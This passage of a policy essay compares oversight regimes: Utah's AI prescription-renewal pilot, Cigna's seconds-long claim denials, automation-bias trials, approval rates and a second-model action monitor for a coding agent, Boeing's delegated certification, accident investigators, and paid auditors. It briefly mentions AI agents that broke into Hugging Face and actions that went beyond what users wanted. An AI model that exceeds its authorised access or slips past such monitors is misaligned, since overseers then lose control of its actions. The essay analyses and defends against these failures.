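The agreement rate is hard to interpret, partly because the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has since begun an independent evaluation. More importantly, the reviewers judged each case on the information the agent had gathered. Suppose a hospital took a patient off a blood pressure drug last week because of failing kidneys, and the patient doesn't tell the agent. The old prescription may still look active in the pharmacy data. The agent recommends renewal, and even a careful doctor who reads only the agent's notes will probably agree. The case would then count as an agreement, although both had made the same mistake.

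Critics of the pilot wanted the state to require access to patients' full medical records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepted that these records matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers, but it required Doctronic only to encourage patients to share them or take a free video appointment. The office argued that a strict rule would hold the agent to a higher standard than many human prescribers meet, and would exclude people who have no regular doctor, about 22% of adults in Utah. It also cited an estimate that 125,000 American deaths a year are linked to not taking medication as prescribed. Comparing the agent with an ideal doctor would leave out the risks of refusing or delaying a renewal.

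The Office's case was weaker where it claimed that the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The list included blood thinners and chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, and the same memorandum called for recent test results before renewals of either. It also recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and the state later did so.

Doctors outside the company raised a more fundamental objection. In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. It argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical decision and complained that it had heard of the agreement only after the system was live. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that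 a doctor was still approving every renewal. It also reminded the board that its role was advisory.

In June the American College of Physicians (2026) warned that agreement rates alone do not establish safety. It opposed any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence, and raised the problem of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar quoted by TechTarget, said that a company may change an AI tool substantially after approval without the same scrutiny.

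Doctronic was still in the first phase seven months after launch, but the state has since widened the programme. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, October 2026) describes a pilot in which Nolla Health's system issues first prescriptions for mild acne, choosing from preapproved creams and other topical treatments. Doctors approve prescriptions in advance for only the first 100 patients. They review the next 500 patients' prescriptions daily, after issue, and later review a weekly sample. Fewer advance reviews seem reasonable for acne cream, which can do less damage than a blood thinner.

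### Cigna's medical directors and 1.2 seconds a claim

Doctors reviewing Doctronic's renewals could at least read the agent's notes. At the American health insurer Cigna, doctors signed claim refusals without opening the patient's file, as Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum.

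Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which checked each test or treatment against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considered it justified. If the patient's diagnosis was not on the list, the claim went to a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, who could reject a whole batch at once. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. A former Cigna doctor told reporters that rejecting 50 claims took about ten seconds.

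Signing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 15,000 hours at three minutes each, or about 47 doctors working full time for the two months. Cigna therefore saved a lot of doctors' time while still producing the signature that many states' insurance rules require when an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds.

Cigna said that PxDx was simple sorting software rather than AI, that it sped up payment of routine claims, and that it did not keep anyone from care because patients had already had the treatment. The last point is fair, but patients still have to pay for the treatment if the claim is denied. A mismatch of codes can also have an innocent explanation, which a doctor can't find in 1.2 seconds.

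Patients sued in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the court dismissed some of their claims but let others proceed, including the argument that Cigna had left to software a decision that its health plans reserved for a medical director. (Who pays when a signatory gets it wrong is a question for courts and insurers.)

Cigna gained financially from the refusals. Experiments can test whether doctors with no such incentive would check a machine properly, which the Cigna case alone can't show.

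### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary references as well as advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received sound advice throughout. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases.

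Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only half the cases contained errors, so if both groups did equally well on the rest, the drop on the cases with errors would be about 28 points. The errors misled many of the doctors even though they had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, other sources to consult and no financial reason to agree with the machine.

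The trial was small, used written cases rather than patients, and had a much higher error rate than a working product would. The result could be too pessimistic, because real errors may be less misleading than planted ones. It could also be too optimistic, because people who see errors in half their cases have more reason to stay alert than people who see them in one case in fifty.

An older experiment indicates how much experience helps. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 breast X-rays on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer, and what appeared to be an AI system suggested a rating for each. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

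| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists corrected wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still made errors on more than half of them.

The radiologists also overruled some correct suggestions. Of the 40 suggestions in the main test, 28 were right, so accepting every one would have given a score of 70%. Applying the percentages above to the same mix of right and wrong suggestions gives the inexperienced group about 62% and the very experienced group about 71%. The inexperienced readers would have scored higher in this artificial test by agreeing with everything. Whether a human check improves on the machine depends on who does the checking, how often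 they catch wrong answers and how often they overrule correct ones.

### Ninety-three approvals in a hundred

Programmers who work with AI agents are asked for more approvals than most doctors are. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks permission before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of these requests and warns that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

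Users who approved 93% of requests may still have been paying attention. If 7% of the requests were bad and users refused exactly those, they reviewed perfectly. But if they refused 7% at random, the approval rate would be the same and they would stop only 7% of the bad requests. Utah's 91% agreement rate is ambiguous for the same reason. To measure how well reviewers catch bad requests, somebody has to know independently which requests deserved refusal.

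Experienced users tend to stop approving each step. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have moved from approving actions beforehand to watching and stepping in, which may be a better use of their attention. Stepping in later works for a mistake in a draft program, which the user can undo, but not for a payment that has already left the bank.

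Anthropic's alternative is a second AI model that decides which actions may go ahead. It is given the user's instructions and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. In a test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, it missed 17%. The second model doesn't tire as a human reviewer does, but it is also a version of Claude and may share some of the agent's blind spots.

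### What an approver needs

An approver needs enough time to disagree, and review time is easy to measure because the software that presents a case can record when the doctor opened it and when they signed. Cigna's average review time became public only because reporters obtained internal records. Utah could ask Doctronic for the same figure every month, under the clause that lets the state request any relevant information. A long review can still be a poor one, as the trial in Pakistan shows, but one or two seconds is hardly enough time to review a case.

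More time won't help a doctor who can read only the agent's own account. If a hospital has stopped a patient's drug, the doctor would learn more from one look at the discharge letter than from ten minutes with the agent's notes. But fetching independent evidence is slow, so a firm has to choose which actions warrant it.

Doctronic's agent decides which cases to hand over to a doctor. In the first five months it handed over 28% of requests, and if doctors stopped checking the rest, their caseload would fall to that 28%. This is a sensible way to keep the volume down, provided the agent hands over the right cases. But the company can adjust how cautious the agent is, and one of its founders told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it writes agreements so that companies gain nothing by handing over fewer cases.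 That seems unlikely to be entirely true, because each hand-over takes up the time of a doctor whom the company has to provide. The threshold for handing over a case needs outside approval at least as much as the individual prescription renewals do.

Approvers must also be able to refuse, and their refusal must be binding. A pharmacist in Utah can stop a doubtful prescription renewal and send it to a doctor without Doctronic's agreement. The medical board had far more expertise than any single pharmacist, but it could only ask for a suspension. Its influence grew after it complained publicly. The state set up a joint working group with the board, now submits new proposals to that group, and plans to have third-party evaluators review them too.

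Defenders of human sign-off point out that humans catch errors machines miss, and the evidence supports them. The most experienced radiologists corrected 45.5% of the wrong suggestions, which would otherwise have gone through. Utah's doctors questioned roughly 65 recommendations per thousand requests. In medicine, even a modest catch rate can justify human review if the errors it stops are serious and the doctors don't hold up too many sound prescriptions.

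The objection does not justify assuming a high catch rate just because a qualified person signed. Utah could measure the rate during the first phase by adding a few fictitious patients with known problems to the doctors' queue, much as the experimenters planted errors, and blocking those renewals before they reached a pharmacy. If the doctors caught nine in ten, the state would have good reason to rely on their other approvals, but if they caught two in ten, 250 approved prescriptions would be weak evidence that the agent was ready to work alone. The same test would suit a bank's payment approvers, and it could help show whether a firm is meeting a legal duty of human oversight such as the EU's.

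## Aviation: company staff who certify for the regulator, and investigators who answer to neither

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, certifies American airliners, but the manufacturer's own employees do most of the checking, much as a prescription in Utah can carry the name of a doctor who never read it. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

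In delegated certification, a regulator lets a company's own staff make official findings on its behalf. For years this seemed to work well. US airlines had a single passenger death in accidents from 2010 to 2018. Then two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

### Boeing employees with the FAA's authority

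The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation, using about 600,000 pages of records and information from whistleblowers.

Under an older form of delegation, the FAA appointed individual engineers, many of them company employees, who dealt directly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created a programme that authorises a whole unit within a company. Boeing then appointed and managed its own designees, about 1,500 of them by the time of the crashes. They acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid and supervised them, and their concerns normally reached the agency through Boeing managers. This spared the FAA's engineers many inquiries. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 42 to 45 staff, about half of them engineers.

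A manufacturer seeking certification for a new design proposes how it will show that each part meets the rules. The FAA decides which findings to make itself and leaves the rest to designees, who check the tests and analyses. The FAA then reviews their work, concentrating on the riskier parts, and approves the design. It intended to delegate well-understood or low-risk items and keep anything novel or critical to safety. On the 737 MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 tasks in 2013, but 79 of 91 by November 2016.

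### How MCAS got through

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the nose rose too far, MCAS moved a control surface on the tail to push the nose back down. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight, and do so again after the pilots corrected it. Relying on one sensor broke an FAA requirement, according to a House Transportation Committee fact sheet on a reform bill (2020).

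Boeing staff came across the danger several times before the aircraft entered service:

| Date | Inside Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic" | Boeing did not report the result |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a designee agreed | Early briefings presented it that way |
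| December 2015 | A designee asked whether one failed sensor could affect MCAS | The question did not reach the FAA |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds. About three hours later, a Boeing pilot asked the FAA to drop MCAS from the flight manual | An official agreed, unaware of the redesign |
| June 2016 | A designee questioned repeated activations after a test pilot had trouble with them. Boeing made minor adjustments | The concern did not reach the FAA |

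According to the minutes of the 2013 meeting, the reason for the plan was that presenting MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which would have made the programme more expensive.

The FAA at first kept the authority to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted the first and delegated the approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the second because it needed corrections, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

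On the Indonesian flight, a faulty sensor made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times before the crash. A different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the day before, and survived because a third pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening. The pilots' manual did not mention MCAS.

Boeing replied that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS, naming it and describing it as "new". The committee accepts that Boeing supplied some of this information. But an international panel of aviation authorities found that separate groups within the FAA had received the details in fragments, so nobody could easily see what they implied. The panel thought that if FAA specialists had known the full design, they would probably have demanded a formal paper on it, which would likely have exposed the danger. The certification produced 88 such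 papers, none specifically about MCAS.

Some of this conduct broke no rule. For example, Boeing had no specific duty to disclose the ten-second test. In 2021, the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the process did not ensure that Boeing's designees were adequately independent. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the designees who responded reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

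Criticism came from both parties. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. The tests took place after the crashes, while the FAA was deciding whether the aircraft could fly again.

### Expertise and volume

Supporters of delegation argue that a manufacturer's engineers know the product far better than any official could, and that a regulator has too much work to do alone. Aviation authorities around the world delegate for these reasons.

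The 737 MAX weakens the argument from expertise less than one might expect, because Boeing's insiders noticed the right problems. Designees asked about both the single sensor and the repeated activations more than two years before the first crash, whereas no reviewer at Knight Capital had asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Colleagues reassured the designees, sometimes wrongly. In June 2016, for example, an adviser to the designees asked what MCAS would do with faulty sensor data and was told that it would shut down immediately. But these insiders worked for a company that wanted to avoid extra training, and they had no duty to tell anyone outside it. An outsider who received their e-mails might have done more good, even with less expertise.

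The volume of work is also a constraint. Replacing 1,500 designees with officials would have made the FAA's Boeing office about 36 times as large. That explains why the FAA had to delegate a great deal, but not why it delegated MCAS. The agency had to know which items were dangerous to keep them under its own review, and it depended on Boeing's descriptions to identify them. Doctronic's agent has a similar influence over its own supervision when it selects which prescriptions a doctor should see.

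Having the FAA do more of the certification itself would not necessarily have solved the problem, because the agency was under pressure too. FAA managers overruled the agency's specialists on a rudder-cable issue on the 737 MAX and on lightning protection for the Boeing 787. In a later survey of the FAA's safety staff, one employee compared meetings with Boeing to bringing toy guns to a knife fight. Only a quarter of the staff responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond.

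A regulator that let an AI developer's engineers certify updates to a payment agent would face the same difficulty. The engineers would probably be the first to notice that an update had made the agent misread certain notices. Whether the forty banks heard about it would depend on whether the engineers could go to the regulator without their manager's permission, and on who decided that the update was too minor for the regulator to examine.

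### What changed, and what Boeing got back

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, including how it can fail. Before the FAA delegates a safety assessment that relies on a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react, it must check those assumptions. The agency also approves each employee a manufacturer selects as a designee. Designees may contact the FAA directly, and managers who interfere with their work risk civil penalties.

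These rules address much of what went wrong with MCAS, though they still rely on somebody inside the company to recognise and report a problem. The inspector general made 14 recommendations and lists two as open. One concerns the rule that decides which modern standards an updated version of an old aircraft must meet. The other would require formal records of approvals by the FAA group that agreed to drop MCAS from the manual.

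After the crashes the FAA also stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to operate, and are the last step in production. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) returned the job to Boeing for all new aircraft of both types, because inspections had produced comparable findings in Boeing's weeks and its own. The decision does not cover approval of the designs, as Airways (2026) notes. It therefore does little to show whether Boeing's designees would now speak up about another MCAS. (In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's broader authority to act on its behalf for three years.)

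When the FAA (2025) began returning certification work to Boeing, it argued that inspectors freed from issuing certificates could spend more time watching critical stages of assembly. An accident in January 2024 supports this argument. A panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed them for a repair and not put them back. The FAA was issuing every 737 MAX certificate itself when that aircraft left the factory, but an inspector at the end of the line could not see behind the cabin wall. An inspector watching the repair might have noticed that the bolts had not been replaced.

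The alternate-week comparison is less informative than it sounds, because Boeing and the FAA checked different aircraft. If each had missed half the defects, their findings would still have matched. A better test would have both inspect the same aircraft without seeing each other's results. Suppose each finds 20 defects, and 10 appear on both lists. Boeing has then caught half of the defects that the FAA found, which suggests that it catches about half of all defects. The total would be about

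20 × 20 / 10 = 40

Together the two have found 30 defects, so about 10 remain. If they tend to miss the same defects, the true number is higher. A regulator could use the same method to compare a bank's reviewers with outside ones, by giving both the same sample of an agent's payments.

### An investigator with no certificates to defend

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) established what had happened to the bolts. It investigates accidents but does not certify aircraft or regulate airlines. In 1975 it became fully independent of the Department of Transportation, which contains the FAA, so that it could criticise the regulator freely. The president appoints its five members for five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party.

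After a major accident, NTSB staff travel to the site, secure the wreckage and recorders, and collect maintenance and training records. The board can subpoena documents and witnesses. It also invites organisations with relevant technical knowledge, typically the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, to take part as "parties". The FAA takes part by right. A party sends engineers or pilots to help establish the facts, but may not send lawyers, insurers or anyone representing claimants. Parties can propose conclusions, but the board analyses the evidence and votes on the probable cause. The board then publishes its report and the factual material behind it.

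The party system gives a small agency access to experts it could not employ itself. The risk is that a company will steer the inquiry, or use what it learns to prepare its defence. During the Alaska Airlines investigation, Boeing gave reporters information that the NTSB had not released. The board kept Boeing as a party but cut off its access to the information the investigation produced. It could do this because it could subpoena whatever it still needed from Boeing.

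The company under investigation does not choose the NTSB, pay it, set the scope of its work or control what it publishes. The board is much weaker on the last of the six questions, what follows from a bad finding. It can't order anyone to follow its recommendations, though the Department of Transportation must respond formally to those addressed to it. After a US Army helicopter and an airliner collided over Washington in January 2025, the NTSB (2026) issued 74 findings and 50 recommendations. Congress had not passed a final bill on them when it left for its August 2026 recess, and the NTSB was publicly urging it to act.

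Resources also limit what the NTSB can do. In one budget request, the agency said it was leading or supporting more than 1,000 domestic investigations and over 200 foreign ones. Its staff fell from 445 in the 2024 financial year to 416 in September 2025, according to its *FY2027 Budget Submission*.

### Why the conclusions stay out of court

By law, nobody may use any part of the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. The board's employees may testify about facts they observed, but not about the board's conclusions. Claimants still have access to the underlying facts, including investigators' factual reports.

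An engineer who remembers the ten-second simulator test on the day after a crash might worry that mentioning it will make the company lose a lawsuit, and the company's lawyers certainly will. But investigators need to hear about the test quickly, since hundreds of similar aircraft may still be flying. Subpoenas can't fully replace voluntary disclosure, because investigators have to know roughly what to ask for, and few would think to ask about one simulator session from six years earlier. The rule makes it a little safer to volunteer such information, because the board's conclusions about what it means will not go before a jury. It also gives the companies less reason to fight over every sentence of the report.

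The benefit is easy to overstate. Claimants can still demand the simulator records themselves, so a cautious lawyer may advise silence. The House committee learned of the test without offering Boeing that protection. Nobody has measured how much more candid the rule makes people, although they have an obvious reason to say less to an inquiry that looks for someone to blame.

Most of the burden falls on claimants, who have to prove the cause again with their own experts, even after an independent agency has spent a year or more establishing it. The manufacturer's engineers have taken part in the investigation from the start. A bereaved family with a large claim can usually find a law firm to fund this work. The unpaid subcontractor in the forty-bank example might have a claim for £30,000 and need £50,000 of expert evidence to prove that the agent's update caused the loss. A law for AI accidents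 could protect what employees tell investigators and still let claimants use the conclusions. Companies would then contest those conclusions harder, but that may be acceptable where many victims have small losses.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US government has tried to copy the NTSB for software. A May 2021 presidential order called for a Cyber Safety Review Board, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022. Its members were government officials and private experts who served alongside their other jobs.

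Its best-known report, published in April 2024, concerned a Chinese hacking group that had broken into Microsoft's e-mail service the year before. The hackers had obtained a secret key that Microsoft used to sign login credentials, which let them forge their own. Microsoft never established how they got the key. The hackers read the mail of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was "inadequate". It also found that Microsoft had published a probable explanation for the loss of the key, later realised it had no evidence for that explanation, and corrected the statement only after repeated questions from the board.

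The board could not punish anyone, but its report had an effect. Microsoft's president told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report, and Microsoft tied part of its executives' pay to security. Microsoft is prominent and sells to the government, so it had stronger reasons to respond than an obscure supplier would have had.

The board depended on cooperation, however, because it had no subpoena power and Congress never gave it any. Some of its members worked for competitors of the companies it might examine, and its deputy chair, a Google executive, stood aside from the Microsoft review. The board also did not control its agenda. The order that created it said it should first review the SolarWinds affair, in which Russian hackers had entered government networks through a supplier's software update. The department assigned it a different subject, and the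 board never reviewed SolarWinds.

In January 2025, on the first day of the new administration, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board. The board was then investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies, and never published a report on them. A president can quickly abolish a board that exists only by executive order. A statute offers more protection, but not complete protection. In May 2025 President Trump removed the NTSB's vice chair before the end of his term, though the NTSB continued to work.

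### An investigator for AI accidents

The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents revived interest in the idea. At an event in August 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, called for mandatory incident reporting and the power to investigate serious cases (LawAI, 2026). The following month, Arnold and a colleague, Stephan Llerena, set out a fuller proposal in a newspaper article, which Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) summarises.

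Arnold and Llerena argue that no federal agency has both the mandate and the expertise to establish what happened at OpenAI. As far as they know, the only outsiders who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that could compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved, and bring in outside experts such as METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. An investigation would start only after a clearly defined trigger and would be limited to the incident. The law could protect some confidential information, and one agency would take priority to avoid duplicate investigations. Incident-reporting rules like those in the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, could alert the agency to incidents.

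A full report on an AI incident could help attackers or reveal trade secrets. Aviation investigators face comparable problems. The NTSB cannot release the audio from a cockpit voice recorder, but it can publish a transcript of the relevant parts. An agency investigating AI incidents could similarly publish the causes and withhold the working details of an attack, as long as the agency, rather than the company, decided what to leave out.

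The shortage of experts is harder to overcome. The policy writer Anton Leicht argues that the US government lacks the necessary talent, and that expertise built up in one agency could be wasted because several are competing for control of AI policy. He proposes that the government secure access for independent evaluators, who already know the laboratories and their staff. They would investigate incidents and also work permanently inside the companies. Leicht considers government officials too intrusive for the permanent role. He accepts that evaluators may grow too close to the companies, and that the government would need some capacity of its own to supervise them.

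The two proposals are compatible on staffing, since Arnold and Llerena also want to use outside experts, but they differ on where the authority comes from. Leicht would prefer a law but doubts that Congress will act in time, so his interim plan relies on the White House telling companies what it wants. That could start next week, whereas a new agency might take years. But like the Cyber Safety Review Board, the plan would depend on the goodwill of one administration. An evaluator who has access only because a company fears angering officials may lose it when those officials lose interest or the findings embarrass them.

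AI incidents may also be too varied for the aviation model. Thousands of aircraft share one design for decades, so the lessons of a crash stay useful. An AI developer may replace a model before investigators finish their report on it, which is a good reason to publish early. The NTSB issued recommendations in September 2019 on how manufacturers should allow for pilots' reactions to several alarms at once, a month before Indonesia published its final report on the first MAX crash. Many lessons would also outlast a particular model, especially those about how a company grants agents access, handles warnings or approves updates. The unread e-mails at Knight and the unanswered questions at Boeing, for example, could have happened with other software.

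AI failures should be easier to investigate than aircraft accidents in one respect, because an investigator can rerun the agent. The investigator could run the same version on the same invoices a thousand times and count how often it went wrong, then change one notice and repeat the runs, which might show which wording had caused the errors. This works only if the company has kept the model, the logs and the agent's instructions. Airlines must preserve wreckage and records after an accident, and Congress could impose a similar duty on AI developers and their customers long before it agreed on who should investigate. That duty would reveal no secrets and require few new experts.

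## Auditors paid by the firms they audit: pollution in Gujarat and breast implants in Europe

Unlike Boeing's designees, outside auditors don't report to managers at the firm they review, but that firm usually chooses them, pays them and can replace them with someone more lenient the next year. Four economists working in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when a firm loses those powers. In Europe, women with fraudulent breast implants have sought damages from the certifier for failing to notice the fraud. The threat of such claims could make certifiers more careful even while their clients still pay them.

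### How Gujarat's factories bought their audits

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to file a yearly environmental audit with the state's pollution regulator. An audit firm visits the factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney smoke, and sends the readings to the factory and the regulator. The factory hires and pays the audit firm.

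The court that created the scheme foresaw the conflict of interest. Audit teams must renew their certification every two years and may audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator can strike off an auditor who files false reports.

These safeguards did not work well. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. At the lower price, many auditors probably skipped some measurements. Plants had no reason to pay for them, and auditors known for leniency could expect more business.

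To find out how false the reports were, the researchers sent staff from engineering colleges unannounced to measure the same pollutants at the same places. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors working under the ordinary system reported that 73% of plants were at between 75% and 100% of the limit and 7% were over it. The colleges found 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. Auditors who invented a reading apparently preferred one just below the limit, perhaps because a very low one would have attracted attention.

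### Four changes at once

The researchers, working with the regulator, took 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly selected about half for a reformed system. It differed from the ordinary one in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, whatever it reported.
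3. Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without announcing their visits.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants continued to hire their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges rechecked a sample from both groups. Across all the pollutants, the results work out roughly as follows:

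| System | Readings over the limit, according to auditors | Readings over the limit, according to rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16% | 44% |
| Reformed | 33% | 39% |

Auditors in the ordinary system reported about a third as many violations as the rechecks found, while those in the reformed system reported more than four-fifths as many. The share of readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit fell by about 80%.

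Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully when the plant had not hired them. The reform therefore did not depend on attracting more honest auditors. This is encouraging for designers of such systems, because changing how auditors are paid is easier than finding auditors who cannot be corrupted.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed group also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings are spread). The reduction was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The size of the effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves it, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons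 to think those readings were genuine.

Only the worst polluters cleaned up, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. When a plant was less than 50% over the limit, fewer than one in ten of the regulator's responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's power. For plants at more than ten times the limit, the figure was over 70%.

### Which change did the work

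The experiment shows that the four changes worked as a package, but not how much each contributed, because every plant in the reformed group received all four. Testing every combination would split the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too few for reliable results.

The evidence about the bonus for accuracy, which began only in the second year, is weaker. Reported pollution in the reformed group then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to its earlier trend, with no such jump in the comparison group. The bonus is the most likely explanation, but something else could have changed that year.

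Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping the measurements, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. Even in the second year, an auditor who made up the readings would have saved about 26,000 rupees and lost at most 17,500 in pay. On these rough averages, cheating was still profitable, so auditors probably also feared losing their certification or future work because of the rechecks.

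Each change also seems to depend on the others. If nobody rechecks the readings, a plant can bribe even an auditor it did not choose. If plants choose their auditors, lenient auditors will still attract clients, even with occasional rechecks. An auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory tests will be tempted to skip them, whoever assigned the job.

The reform cost about $1,300 per plant. The researchers tentatively put the benefits of lower pollution at $7,300, but that estimate relies on strong assumptions. They also followed the plants for only two years, and in the longer run the colleges might start colluding with the auditors they recheck.

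### What TÜV Rheinland checked

European manufacturers of medical devices also choose their own certifiers. These "notified bodies" are organisations, often private, that an EU state authorises to certify that products comply with EU law. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, chose TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company.

TÜV Rheinland examined PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and inspecting implants. From 2004, after the EU had moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV Rheinland also certified the design. The design file specified a silicone gel made by an American company, Nusil. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never had the implants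 themselves examined.

In October 2002 PIP began filling implants with an unapproved industrial silicone gel. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, describes how employees concealed this. They hid the gel when they heard auditors were coming and removed its purchase from the computer records. But they did not falsify the records for the approved gel. Those records showed that PIP bought none in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants that should have contained it.

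French health inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010. The implants were prone to early rupture and the gel could cause inflammation, so the authorities advised women to have them removed as a precaution. PIP went into liquidation the same month, and French courts later convicted its managers of fraud. Because PIP was bankrupt, thousands of women sought compensation from the certifier.

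### One fraud, two answers

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that it would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what EU law required of a notified body.

The court held in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But it had to be alert, and once it had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to establish whether the certificate should stand. The court also held that certification exists to protect patients, which a lower German court had denied, but left each country to decide whether patients could claim damages from a careless certifier.

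Treating every manufacturer as a suspected fraudster would be expensive, so some limit on the duty to inspect makes sense. But a certifier that seldom looks closely will rarely find the evidence that would oblige it to investigate further, which at PIP was in the purchasing records.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice cleared TÜV Rheinland in June 2017. It held that the company could rely on PIP's documents and did not have to make surprise visits or test the implants, according to *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026), a paper on what AI assessors can learn from financial auditors and product certifiers. The court later accepted that patients might be able to sue a notified body for negligence, depending on the facts.

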